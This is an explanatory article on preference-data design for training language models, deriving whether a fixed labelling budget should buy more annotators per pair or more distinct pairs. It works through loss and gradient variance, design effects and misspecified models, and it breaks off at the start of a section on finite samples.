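# More annotators per preference pair or more distinct pairs: which reduces the variance of a preference-based training objective

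## What is a preference pair, and why do its labels vary?

A preference pair is a prompt to a language model and two candidate responses to it. An annotator, either a person or another AI model, reads both responses and marks the better one, and this judgement is called a label. Developers collect thousands of labels and use them to tune language models, because comparisons are often easier to collect than example answers written by experts. The best-known version of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 to make InstructGPT. Their annotators preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

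Annotators often disagree, though, and labels cost money. A developer with a fixed budget can buy several labels for each pair, which gives a more precise measure of what people think of that pair, or one label for each of many more pairs. Which choice leaves less random variation in the training objective depends on where the variation comes from.

### One pair, from collection to training

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the MultiPref dataset in which four annotators compared two responses to the same prompt. The prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is better for a gift. The first response is 356 words long and works through a numbered list of factors. The second is 53 words long and says the choice depends on personal preference.

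Other projects collect their pairs differently. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at every turn. The worker picked one and the conversation continued from there, so a typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. The InstructGPT team had an annotator rank four to nine responses to one prompt, which produces 6 to 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them together as if they were separate data points, the model overfitted in a single pass, so a count of pairs can overstate how much independent data a dataset holds.

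Whatever the interface, the label used in training is usually binary, with y = 1 if the annotator chose the first response and y = 0 if they chose the second. The preference rate p* is the share of the whole annotator population that would choose the first response, and nobody observes it directly. If three quarters of the people the developer might have hired would choose the long necklace answer, then p* = 0.75, and one label is the choice of one person drawn from that population.

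To connect preference rates to something a model can learn, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. Call the responses a and b. Each has a score r, and only the difference between the scores matters:

p* = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))] = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function.

Equal scores give a preference rate of one half, and a difference of about 1.10 gives 0.75. The assumption rules out, for instance, a population in which majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a.

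The model in training has its own score difference for the pair, the margin Δ, and so its own predicted preference rate σ(Δ). The log loss penalises it for giving a low probability to the label that the annotator actually chose:

loss(Δ, y) = −y log σ(Δ) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(Δ)) = log(1 + exp(Δ)) − yΔ.

This one formula covers two common methods, which differ only in the source of the margin. In RLHF a separate network, the reward model, outputs a score for each response, and Δ is the difference between the two scores. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards high-scoring responses. In direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, there is no separate network, and the language model's own probabilities supply the margin:

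Δ = β log[π(a) / π_ref(a)] − β log[π(b) / π_ref(b)].

π(a) is the probability of response a, given the prompt, under the model in training. π_ref(a) is its probability under a fixed reference model, usually the same model before this stage of tuning. The constant β controls how far the tuned model can move from the reference.

If the model's margin on the necklace pair is 1.10, it predicts a preference rate of 0.75 for the long answer. An annotator who picks the long answer produces a loss of 0.29, and one who picks the short answer produces a loss of 1.39. The difference between the two losses equals the margin. Averaged over the whole population, the loss is log(1 + exp(Δ)) − p*Δ, which is lowest exactly where σ(Δ) = p*. The best possible model for this pair therefore predicts 75% and still has an average loss of 0.56. Real reward models can come close to matching the preference rates.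 Bai and colleagues found that score differences from a model trained on helpfulness data matched the observed rates very well, while a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident.

### Two accidents of sampling

If the developer repeated the collection many times, with new pairs and new annotators, and computed the average loss of one fixed model each time, the results would differ. Their variance is their average squared distance from their mean. The square root of the variance, called the standard error, gives the typical distance from that mean in the units of the loss. Bias is the distance between that mean and the quantity the developer meant to measure, and it remains however large the sample is.

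Chance affects both which pairs enter the batch and which annotators label them. The batch may happen to contain many easy questions, or many on which the model does badly, and the necklace question may go to someone from the minority of one in four. For a single pair, one label has variance p*(1 − p*), and the average of m labels from independently chosen annotators has a standard error of √(p*(1 − p*)/m). For the necklace pair, that is 0.43 with one label, 0.22 with four and 0.11 with sixteen. Adding labels to a pair does not reduce the variation that comes from which pairs entered the batch.

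Response order may bias preference labels. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Alternatively, people may favour the response they read last, in which case even a hundred labels per pair would not remove the bias.

### Mistakes, inconsistency and taste

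A mistake is a label that the annotator would withdraw if shown what they missed, such as a factual error in the response they chose. An annotator is inconsistent when they answer the same question differently on different occasions. Differences of taste remain even when all annotators have read carefully and would each give the same answer again.

Zhang and colleagues read samples of disagreements from MultiPref and from HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset, and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per case. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and an underspecified prompt in 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may miss or weigh differently, were a factor in 14% and 24%. The samples were small and the readers agreed only moderately on how to sort them, so the percentages are imprecise, but taste and ambiguity were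 clearly more common causes than carelessness.

Inconsistency is harder to isolate. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs from HH-RLHF in two ways at different times, once by choosing between the responses and once by rating each response alone. The choice implied by a student's ratings matched that same student's direct choice only 60% of the time, or 88% if "no preference" counts as compatible with anything. Part of that gap must come from the change of format, so 60% is no pure measure of wavering. Nor does wavering seem confined to a few bad workers whom a developer could dismiss. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026)

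 reports a smooth spread of inconsistency across the annotators of the PluriHarms dataset, with no separate cluster of bad ones.

With a fresh annotator for every label, all three sources affect the same p*. If everyone prefers the first response but one annotator in ten mislabels the pair by mistake, the fraction of labels favouring that response approaches 0.9, and more labels only make that estimate more precise. When annotators differ in taste, however, the split is part of what the developer wants to know. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for this view and urges dataset makers to release every annotator's label. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains on the soft label, the fraction of a pair's labels that favour a response. This requires at least two labels per pair, and most comparisons in one of the paper's four datasets had only one,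 so they could not be used.

### How often annotators agree

InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), on privacy in AI agents, reports 78.1% agreement, and *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80%. Agreement was lower for HH-RLHF, where Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63% of some 320 comparisons, though the researchers suspected the sample was poor. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, students could also answer "no preference", and they gave the same answer on 59% of pairs.

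If ties are not allowed, two independently chosen annotators agree on a pair with probability 1 − 2p*(1 − p*), where p*(1 − p*) is the variance of a single label. Agreement of 72.6% therefore implies that this variance averages about 0.137 across pairs, a little over half of the 0.25 that coin-flipping would produce.

Many papers instead report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. A weighted version penalises large differences more. Zhang and colleagues computed a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Much higher published figures describe filtered data, so the kappa before filtering is the relevant one for deciding how many labels to buy. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the kappa was 0.489 before filtering. It rose to 0.843 after the team kept only the three most similar labels per pair and dropped pairs on which even those were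 far apart, and to 0.878 after they also dropped pairs with an average near zero.

Agreement also depends on whom the developer hires, so a preference rate is always specific to a particular population of annotators. MultiPref has two labels per pair from crowdworkers and two from screened experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, on a scale that allowed ties. Even where each group was unanimous, the groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of pairs.

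### How many labels datasets collect

One label per pair is the usual design. Ouyang and colleagues give cost as the reason. Bai and colleagues hoped that diverse data would be worth about as much for the money as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. Repeated labels were impossible in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) because each of the 1,500 participants rated only the responses in their own conversations. MultiPref has four labels per pair, but *ResponseRank* (2025) uses one, picked at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection".

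Several newer datasets include multiple labels per pair. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected three to five labels for every pair, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, sent some prompts to ten or more people to measure how preferences vary. *HPSv3* (2025), on generated images, collected up to 19 labels per pair. *MER 2026* (2026), on descriptions of emotion in videos, provides one training set of each design. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, instead had language models generate roughly 500,000 comparisons from the survey answers of 2,000 people, with no repeated labels.

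| Dataset | Size | Labels per pair | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 33,000 prompts, 6 to 36 pairs each | mostly 1 | Ouyang and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF (2022) | about 162,000 pairs | 1 | Bai and colleagues |
| PRISM (2024) | 27,172 sets of up to four responses | 1 | Kirk and colleagues |
| MultiPref (2024) | 10,461 pairs | 4 | Jha |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | 7,118 pairs after filtering | 3 to 5, closest 3 used | Wang and colleagues |
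| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 pairs after filtering | 3 to 5, closest 3 used | Wang and colleagues |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 233,319 choices, mostly among four responses | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Zhang and colleagues |
| HPSv3 (2025, images) | 1.17 million pairs after filtering | 9 to 19 on the commissioned part | *HPSv3* |
| MER 2026 (video) | 574 pairs and 2,096 pairs | majority vote and 1 | *MER 2026* |
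| PrivacyAlign (2026) | 1,350 pairs | about 2.6 | *PrivacyAlign* |
| PLURAL (2026) | about 500,000 synthetic pairs | 1 | Agarwal and colleagues |

### The question, stated exactly

Let T be the number of labels the developer can afford, n the number of distinct pairs and m the number of labels on each, so that T = nm. MultiPref's makers spent 41,844 labels on 10,461 pairs. At one label each, the same number would have covered 41,844 pairs. For a fixed model, the training objective is the average loss over all the labels:

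L = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ [log(1 + exp(Δᵢ)) − yᵢⱼΔᵢ],

where i runs over the pairs and j over the labels of each pair. The margin Δᵢ is the same for every label on a pair; only yᵢⱼ changes from one annotator to the next. Assume for now that every label costs the same, that finding a new pair costs nothing extra, and that pairs and annotators are independent draws from large populations. Among all the ways of splitting T into n times m, which gives L the smallest variance?

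## How does the variance of the objective divide between pairs and annotators?

Under the assumptions just listed, one label on each of T different pairs gives the smallest variance. The proof uses the law of total variance. When random quantities are grouped, their total variance equals the variance of the group averages plus the average variance within the groups. In preference data, each pair is a group, and the labels on that pair are its members.

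### The derivation

Take a single pair with m labels and average its m losses. Call the result A. Its value depends on which pair entered the dataset and on which m annotators judged it, and the law separates the two:

Var(A) = Var(E[A | pair]) + E[Var(A | pair)].

E[A | pair] is the average loss that the whole annotator population would produce on that pair. It does not depend on m, and its variance across pairs is the between-pair variance, V_pair. Var(A | pair) measures how much A moves when different annotators judge the same pair. An average of m independent judgements has one m-th of the variance of a single judgement, so averaging over pairs gives V_label/m, where V_label is the within-pair variance for one label. The objective L is the average of n independent copies of A, which divides everything by n:

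Var(L) = (V_pair + V_label/m) / n.

The variance can be split this way for data other than preferences. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) does so for benchmark scores, with questions in place of pairs and a model's repeated answers in place of labels.

The derivation assumes that the pairs are independent draws. InstructGPT's overlapping pairs break this assumption, so the effective n there is closer to the number of prompts. The derivation also assumes a different annotator for every label, because an annotator who judges hundreds of pairs makes the losses on those pairs correlated. Finally, the developer must fix the model's parameters before the labels arrive. Once training has fitted the margins to the labels, the two are no longer independent, so the gradient and the trained model need a separate argument.

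The derivation assumes only that each label is a random draw that favors the first response with probability p*, as in *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025). It does not need the Bradley-Terry model, so it holds even when majority preferences are cyclic (A over B, B over C, and C over A), because every pair still has a preference rate.

### What the two variances contain

For the log loss, both variances have explicit formulas. The loss, log(1 + exp(Δ)) − yΔ, is linear in the label: y enters once, multiplied by the margin. Averaging over the population therefore replaces y with p*, and a label variance of p*(1 − p*) turns into a loss variance of Δ²p*(1 − p*):

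V_pair = Var[log(1 + exp(Δ)) − p*Δ]

V_label = E[Δ²p*(1 − p*)].

On the necklace pair, with a margin of 1.10 and a preference rate of 0.75, one label contributes a variance of about 1.21 × 0.1875 = 0.23. With a margin of zero, it would contribute none, because the loss is then log 2, or 0.69, whichever response the annotator picks. At the start of DPO, the model is identical to the reference model, so every margin is zero and the objective has no variance, however much the annotators disagree.

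So V_label depends on the model as well as the annotators. It is large when the model is confident about pairs that people disagree on. An agreement rate alone is not enough to calculate V_label, because V_label weights each pair by its squared margin and agreement rates do not measure margins.

V_pair measures how much the model's average loss varies from pair to pair. If the model matches every preference rate p* exactly, its average loss on a pair is −p* log p* − (1 − p*) log(1 − p*), which is zero when annotators are unanimous and 0.69 when they split evenly. Even a perfect model therefore has between-pair variance, unless every pair in the population is equally contested.

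### Two comparisons with opposite answers

In a small example, half the pairs are fairly clear, with Δ = 2 and p* = 0.9, and half are contested, with Δ = 0.5 and p* = 0.6. The average loss is 2.127 − 1.8 = 0.327 on a clear pair and 0.974 − 0.3 = 0.674 on a contested one. Each is 0.174 from the overall mean, so V_pair = 0.174² ≈ 0.030. The label variance is 4 × 0.09 = 0.36 on the clear pairs and 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.06 on the contested ones, which averages to V_label = 0.21. Annotators agree far more often on the clear pairs, but those pairs contribute six times as much label variance because the model's margin on them is four times as large.

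V_label is seven times V_pair in this example. Whether this favours repeated labels depends on what the developer holds fixed.

If the number of pairs is fixed, more labels always help, but only up to a point. They shrink V_label/m and leave V_pair alone, so the variance falls towards a floor of V_pair/n that no number of annotators can lower. If the total number of labels is fixed, every extra label on one pair costs a new pair. Substituting n = T/m into the formula gives

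Var(L) = (m·V_pair + V_label) / T.

The label term is now V_label/T however the labels are split, because T labels average out annotator noise equally well on T pairs or on T/10. The pair term grows in proportion to m. One label per pair is therefore best whenever V_pair is above zero, and all splits tie when it is zero. The relative size of the two variances affects only the proportion by which repeated labels raise the total variance.

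The table gives the standard error of L in the example under each comparison.

| Labels per pair (m) | 1,000 pairs, as many labels as needed | 10,000 labels, as many pairs as they cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
| 5 | 0.0085 | 0.0060 |
| 10 | 0.0072 | 0.0072 |
| unlimited | 0.0055 | not possible |

For the same 10,000 labels, putting one label on each of 10,000 pairs gives a lower error than putting ten on each of 1,000 pairs. The error with 10,000 pairs is 0.0049, which is below 0.0055, the floor for 1,000 pairs with unlimited annotators. The middle column shows the error halving as m goes from 1 to 10, but that alone doesn't make repeated labels the better choice, because the number of labels also grows tenfold.

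*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calculates how variance falls when a model answers each of a fixed number n of benchmark questions K times. Scores are 0 or 1, and the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance of the average score by a third, four by half and six by five ninths, and the reduction cannot exceed two thirds. Repeated answers therefore make sense for a benchmark with a set list of questions and answers that are easy to generate. If the total number of answers were fixed and new questions could be added freely, the result would reverse under the same formula, with two answers per question raising the variance by a third and four doubling it.

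The supply of pairs can also run out. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) analyses a benchmark in which the evaluator samples n items from a finite list of N₀. The item-to-item part of the variance is then multiplied by 1 − n/N₀, which reaches zero when the sample covers the whole list. For a developer who cares only about a particular pool of pairs, the best plan is still to label every pair once, after which any remaining money can only buy repeated labels. Most preference datasets, however, are samples from a much larger stream of possible prompts, so the factor stays close to 1.

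### The design effect

Dividing the variance at m labels per pair by the variance at one label per pair, with T fixed, gives the price of repetition as a single number:

(m·V_pair + V_label) / (V_pair + V_label) = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, V_pair/(V_pair + V_label), which is also the correlation between the losses of two labels on the same pair. Medical statisticians use the same ratio when patients are grouped by doctors' practice, as in *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level*. The whole expression is called the design effect. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses it to work out how many extra students a trial needs when it assigns whole seminar groups, rather than individuals, to a teaching method. Students in one group resemble each other, so another student from the same group adds less information than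 a student from a new group. Most intraclass correlations in such studies lie between 0 and 0.20.

The example's value, 0.125, falls in that range. Its design effect is 1.50 at five labels per pair and 2.13 at ten. Dividing T by the design effect gives an effective sample size, an interpretation that *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) traces to the statistician Leslie Kish. For example, 10,000 labels in groups of ten are equivalent to about 4,700 labels on separate pairs. If MultiPref had the example's variances, its 41,844 labels, four to a pair, would be equivalent to about 30,400. When the number of labels per pair exceeds 1/ρ, here about eight, putting each label on a separate pair gives a lower variance than even unlimited labels on the original pairs.

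Treating labels on the same pair as independent makes the standard error too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* warns against the same mistake when several answers belong to the same question. In the example, a developer who treated ten labels on each of 1,000 pairs as 10,000 independent observations would report a standard error of 0.0049, when the true figure is 0.0072.

The size of ρ for real preference losses depends on the model and the data, but a second calculation suggests that the example is not unusual. If preference rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the model matched them all, V_pair would be 0.035, V_label 0.215 and ρ 0.14. To measure ρ on real data, a developer needs a pilot sample with two labels per pair. The covariance between the two losses, taken across pairs, estimates V_pair, and half their average squared difference estimates V_label. With one label per pair,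 the developer can estimate only the sum of V_pair and V_label. That sum is enough to compute a valid standard error for a dataset with single labels, but not to estimate how much higher the variance would have been if the same number of labels had been collected on fewer pairs.

Measurements from a related problem show how widely the correlation can vary. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tune language models on mathematics problems and score each candidate model by the share of sampled answers that are correct. They derive the same formula for k answers to each problem and conclude that, for a fixed number of answers, one per problem is most informative. Their estimates of ρ for ten models, based on groups of four answers, range from 0.03 to 0.67, so groups of four inflate the variance by a factor of 1.09 to 3.00.

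The correlation is lowest for DeepSeek-7B, which solves about 1% of the problems, and highest for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which solves 66%. Qwen's four answers to a problem all received the same score 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected for independent answers, and the four were worth only 1.3 independent answers. These correlations are between answers scored right or wrong, so their values do not carry over to preference losses. They do show that, with only four repeats, the variance can be anywhere from barely higher to three times higher than it would be with independent answers.

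Evidence from human labels suggests the same. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) predicts how a panel of annotators will label emotions in dialogue when only some of their votes are known. The second additional vote on an item improved predictions, but less than the first. On the IEMOCAP dataset, the first reduced the prediction loss by 0.583 and the second by 0.221. The reductions were 0.578 and 0.184 on M3ED, and 0.180 and 0.069 on EmoWOZ. In a simulation on held-out data, spreading a fixed budget of votes over all items beat concentrating it on fewer items at all 15 budgets tested, and the difference was significant at 14. These results concern the accuracy of predictions about the panel, not the variance of a training objective, and the paper confines its conclusion to its own datasets.

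### The difference between two models

Training does not need the exact value of L. It needs to know which of two settings of the parameters has the lower loss, and both settings face the same pairs and the same labels. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* notes that the law of total variance applies just as well to the difference between two models' scores. For the log loss, with margins Δ₁ and Δ₂, the difference on one label is

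log(1 + exp(Δ₁)) − log(1 + exp(Δ₂)) − y(Δ₁ − Δ₂).

This is also linear in y, so the same derivation applies and m = 1 is still the best split. The within-pair variance is now E[(Δ₁ − Δ₂)²p*(1 − p*)], which is small when the two models have similar margins.

Repeated labels can have a much smaller effect on the standard error when the quantity of interest is the difference in loss between two models, though. Suppose we compare the example's model with one whose margins are half as large, 1 and 0.25. V_pair for the difference is 0.0018 and V_label is 0.0525, which makes ρ about 0.03. Ten labels per pair raise the standard error of the difference by 14%, against 46% for the loss itself. Much of what makes a pair easy or hard affects both models alike and cancels in the subtraction, while the annotators' noise cancels less completely. A calculation based on L alone can therefore exaggerate how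 much precision a developer loses by collecting repeated labels.

### Squared error against a soft label

Some methods replace the log loss with a squared error. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trains an ensemble of reward functions. The ensemble's prediction q is the weighted share of reward functions that score the first response higher, and the aim is for q to match p*. Because p* is unobserved, training minimises (q − s)², where s is the soft label from m annotators.

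The soft label is itself noisy, so this loss is too high on average. The paper's Lemma 1 shows by how much. Write q − s as (q − p*) + (p* − s) and square it. The result has three parts: (q − p*)², which is the error of interest; a cross term, 2(q − p*)(p* − s), which averages to zero because the average of s is p*; and (p* − s)², which averages to the variance of the soft label. Hence

expected loss = E[(q − p*)²] + C, where C = E[p*(1 − p*)]/m.

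C is at most 1/(4m). With InstructGPT's average p*(1 − p*) of 0.137, C would be 0.137 at one label per pair and 0.034 at four. It depends on the annotators and on m but not on the ensemble, so it raises every ensemble's loss equally and doesn't change which ensemble is best. The lemma also holds at m = 1, although the paper's experiments used only pairs with repeated labels. C does matter when the loss is used to measure quality, because a perfect ensemble would still have a positive loss, and the loss would be smaller on a dataset with more labels per pair even if the ensemble were no better.

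The variance of this loss behaves differently from that of the log loss, and repeated labels appear to reduce it. If a model predicts 0.9 and 0.6 exactly for the example's pairs, the standard error of the average squared error with 10,000 labels is about 0.0020 at one label per pair, 0.0011 at five and 0.0008 at ten.

This is because s is squared in the loss. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* gives the general rule for estimates with a squared term. At a fixed total number of calls, noise that enters linearly contributes the same variance however the evaluator splits the calls between items and repeats. With more repeats per item, noise that enters quadratically contributes less, but variance between items contributes more. The best number of repeats is the square root of the quadratic-noise coefficient divided by the between-item variance, and it can be well above one.

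For training, however, the apparent advantage is an illusion. Expanding the square gives q² − 2qs + s², and the s² at the end contains no trace of the model. It is also the only place where the label noise enters quadratically. In the difference between two models' losses it cancels and leaves

q₁² − q₂² − 2(q₁ − q₂)s,

which is linear in the soft label. The rule for the log loss then applies again: with T fixed, one label per pair gives the most precise comparison of any two models. Repeated labels steady the reported value of the squared error without making it any easier to tell a better model from a worse one.

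The same paper also bounds the error for all ensembles at once, including whichever one training happens to select. (It writes N for the number of pairs and n for the labels on each; the formula below keeps n for pairs.) Theorem 4 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss on the dataset differs from its expected value, C included, by no more than

√(2d′ log(en/d′)/n) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n))

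for every ensemble of k reward functions. Here e is the base of natural logarithms and d′ = 20(d + 1)k log(2(d + 1)k), where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of choices the reward functions can produce. The bound shrinks as the number of pairs grows, and the number of labels per pair does not appear in it. Taken at face value, it too recommends spending every label on a new pair.

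The bound supports that advice only weakly. Its proof uses only the fact that each squared error lies between 0 and 1, which is true for any m, so it ignores how repeated labels affect the spread of the losses. The bound is also very loose. For a single reward function that is linear in a 4,096-dimensional embedding, a common size, d′ can be as large as 740,000, and the bound then stays above 0.1 until the dataset has more than a billion pairs. The variance formula is exact, but it holds only for a model chosen before the labels were collected.

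## Does the same answer hold for the gradient and the trained model?

The same answer holds only in part. For a fixed number of labels, one label per pair still gives the least noisy gradient, but repeated labels usually reduce the gradient's precision much less than the loss's. They don't reduce it at all at the optimum of a well-specified model, meaning one that can reproduce p* exactly for every pair. In that case, only the total number of labels T matters in a large enough sample. Distinct pairs are better again when the model cannot match every preference rate, or when the dataset has too few pairs for the number of feature weights the model must learn.

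### A precise loss and a good model

Even when the loss has no variance, the gradient can still vary with the labels. This happens, for example, at the start of DPO, where the loss is the same whichever response is labeled as preferred, but the label still changes the direction in which the parameters should move.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, aim for a precise loss. For each pair, they compare the loss from a single label with the loss that the true preference rate would give. They calculate that estimating a preference rate between 0.3 and 0.7 with a 10% margin of error would take 28 to 97 labels on that pair, depending on the rate and the confidence level. They judge this too expensive and instead discard pairs on which a first reward model gives the two responses similar scores.

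Training doesn't need an accurate preference rate for each pair, though. If p* = 0.75, a single label is off by either 0.25 or 0.75, but the errors on different pairs are independent and tend to cancel when averaged. Over 10,000 such pairs, the average label has a standard error of 0.004. The filtered data did produce better reward models in Lin and colleagues' experiments, but that is evidence about which pairs to keep, not about how many labels each should have.

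### The gradient of one label

The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes with respect to the model's parameters, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Write ∇Δ for the gradient of the margin. The loss is log(1 + exp(Δ)) − yΔ. The slope of its first term with respect to Δ is σ(Δ), and the slope of its second is −y, so the chain rule gives

gradient for one label = (σ(Δ) − y)∇Δ.

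On the necklace pair, where the model predicts 0.75, a vote for the long answer contributes −0.25∇Δ and a vote for the short one contributes 0.75∇Δ. If three quarters of annotators choose the long answer, these contributions cancel. In general, the average contribution over the population is (σ(Δ) − p*)∇Δ, which is the model's error on a pair multiplied by the sensitivity of its margin to the parameters.

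Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a matching result for DPO. One training step raises a response's probability if its true win rate exceeds the rate implied by the model and lowers it if the true rate is smaller, by an amount proportional to the gap. On a finite dataset, the observed share of wins replaces the true win rate.

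The law of total variance splits the gradient's variance in the same way as it split the variance of the loss. Because the gradient has many components, each part is now a matrix:

B = Var[(σ(Δ) − p*)∇Δ]

W = E[p*(1 − p*)∇Δ∇Δᵀ]

Cov(∇L) = (B + W/m)/n = (mB + W)/T.

B is the between-pair part and W is the within-pair part for one label. With T fixed, raising m never reduces the variance, so one label per pair is still best. But B depends on the model's errors, whereas V_pair depends on its losses. A pair on which annotators split evenly has a high loss even under a perfect model, but adds nothing to B once the model predicts the split.

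In the earlier example with clear and contested pairs, the model predicts preference rates of 0.881 and 0.622, while the actual rates are 0.9 and 0.6. For a parameter to which every margin is equally sensitive (∇Δ = 1), B is 0.0004 and W is 0.165. Ten labels per pair therefore raise the variance of the gradient by about 2%, whereas they more than doubled the variance of the loss.

### When a repeated label is worth as much as a new pair

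At the optimum of a well-specified model, σ(Δ) = p* on every pair, so B is zero whatever the values of ∇Δ. The covariance of the gradient is then W/T, which does not depend on m.

The trained parameters inherit this property in large samples. Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the loss on the dataset and θ₀ those that minimise the expected loss. The gradient of L is zero at θ̂. For a small difference between the two, it is also approximately ∇L(θ₀) + H(θ̂ − θ₀), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss. Solving for the difference gives θ̂ − θ₀ ≈ −H⁻¹∇L(θ₀), and therefore

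Cov(θ̂) ≈ H⁻¹(mB + W)H⁻¹/T.

Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance because H⁻¹ appears on both sides. *Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) derives the split into two sources for data with one response per observation. Dividing W by m extends this split to repeated labels, by the same argument as for the loss.

For a well-specified model, H equals W and the formula reduces to W⁻¹/T. W is then the Fisher information of an average label, which measures how much information one label provides about the parameters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives its form for a reward model that is linear in a set of features. Each label contributes σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ))xxᵀ, where x is the difference between the two responses' features. These contributions add, so ten labels on one random pair contribute as much on average as one label on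 each of ten random pairs.

Suppose a model can distinguish the example's two kinds of pair and has one parameter for the margin of each. The correct margins are 2.20 for clear pairs and 0.41 for contested ones. With 10,000 labels, half on each kind, the formula gives standard errors of 0.047 and 0.029. These are the same whether 10,000 pairs get one label each or 1,000 pairs get ten each. All clear pairs share one parameter and have the same correct margin, so it makes no difference which clear pair receives the next label.

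This equivalence holds on average, but particular labels can carry much more or less information. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models annotators whose attention varies between comparisons. Attention multiplies the score difference before it enters the logistic function, so an even split of labels can mean that the responses are equally good or that annotators barely read them. When the multiplied difference is small, the information in a label is proportional to the square of attention, so if attention halves, it takes about four labels to supply the information one did before. If the prompt itself causes the inattention, for example because the responses are too long to read properly, collecting more labels for it adds little information.

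### What brings the between-pair term back

If the model's only parameter is a margin shared by every pair in the example, it cannot predict both 0.9 and 0.6. Its best fit is a margin of 1.10, which predicts 0.75 for every pair and is off by 0.15 on each, so B is now 0.0225. With 10,000 labels, the standard error of the margin is 0.023 at one label per pair and 0.033 at ten, an increase of 44%. The standard error rises because the fitted margin depends on the mix of clear and contested pairs, which varies more by chance among 1,000 pairs than among 10,000.

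A larger sample doesn't make this effect negligible. Buja and colleagues show that misspecification adds sampling variability of the same order as the noise in the responses, so with m fixed both shrink in proportion to 1/√n. They also consider misspecification nearly universal in real data. The extra variability comes from drawing the pairs at random. *Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors* (2026) notes that sandwich standard errors are conservative for regressions on fixed inputs. By the same logic, a developer who cares only about one pool of pairs and labels all of it should not count B.

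Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that language models are misspecified in this sense too, because a model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response. They prove that DPO then finds the closest fit the model can express, weighting each pair by how often annotators compared it. In one of their examples, three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the model can raise the probability of the first only by lowering that of the second. If most comparisons are between the first and the third, then even with unlimited error-free labels, DPO favours the first response over the second, which is the best.

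The allocation of labels can therefore change the result of training as well as its precision. Giving every pair the same number of labels, m, does not change the pairs' relative weights. Buying extra labels only for contested pairs gives those pairs more influence on a misspecified model, unless the developer reduces their weight to compensate.

B is also large early in training, when σ(Δ) is far from p* even if the model could eventually match it. At the start of DPO, all predictions are 0.5, so the errors in the example are −0.4 and −0.1. B is again 0.0225, and ten labels per pair would roughly double the variance of the gradient. But the gradient is also large at this stage, averaging −0.25. In a batch of 64 labels, its standard error is 0.054 with 64 pairs and 0.063 with four labels on each of 16 pairs. Either batch gives a clear direction, so the between-pair noise does little harm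 here.

Systematic labelling errors are a separate problem because they change the margin that training converges to. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows that DPO's target margin on a pair becomes log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the preference rate in the noisy labels. Suppose that 90% of people prefer the first response and a random tenth of labels are flipped. Then q is 0.82, and the fitted margin approaches 1.52 instead of 2.20 under both designs.

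### Why distinct pairs still win in finite samples

The claim that only T matters assumes a sample so large that its pairs represent the population almost perfectly. Linear regression shows what happens with smaller samples, because its error has an exact formula.

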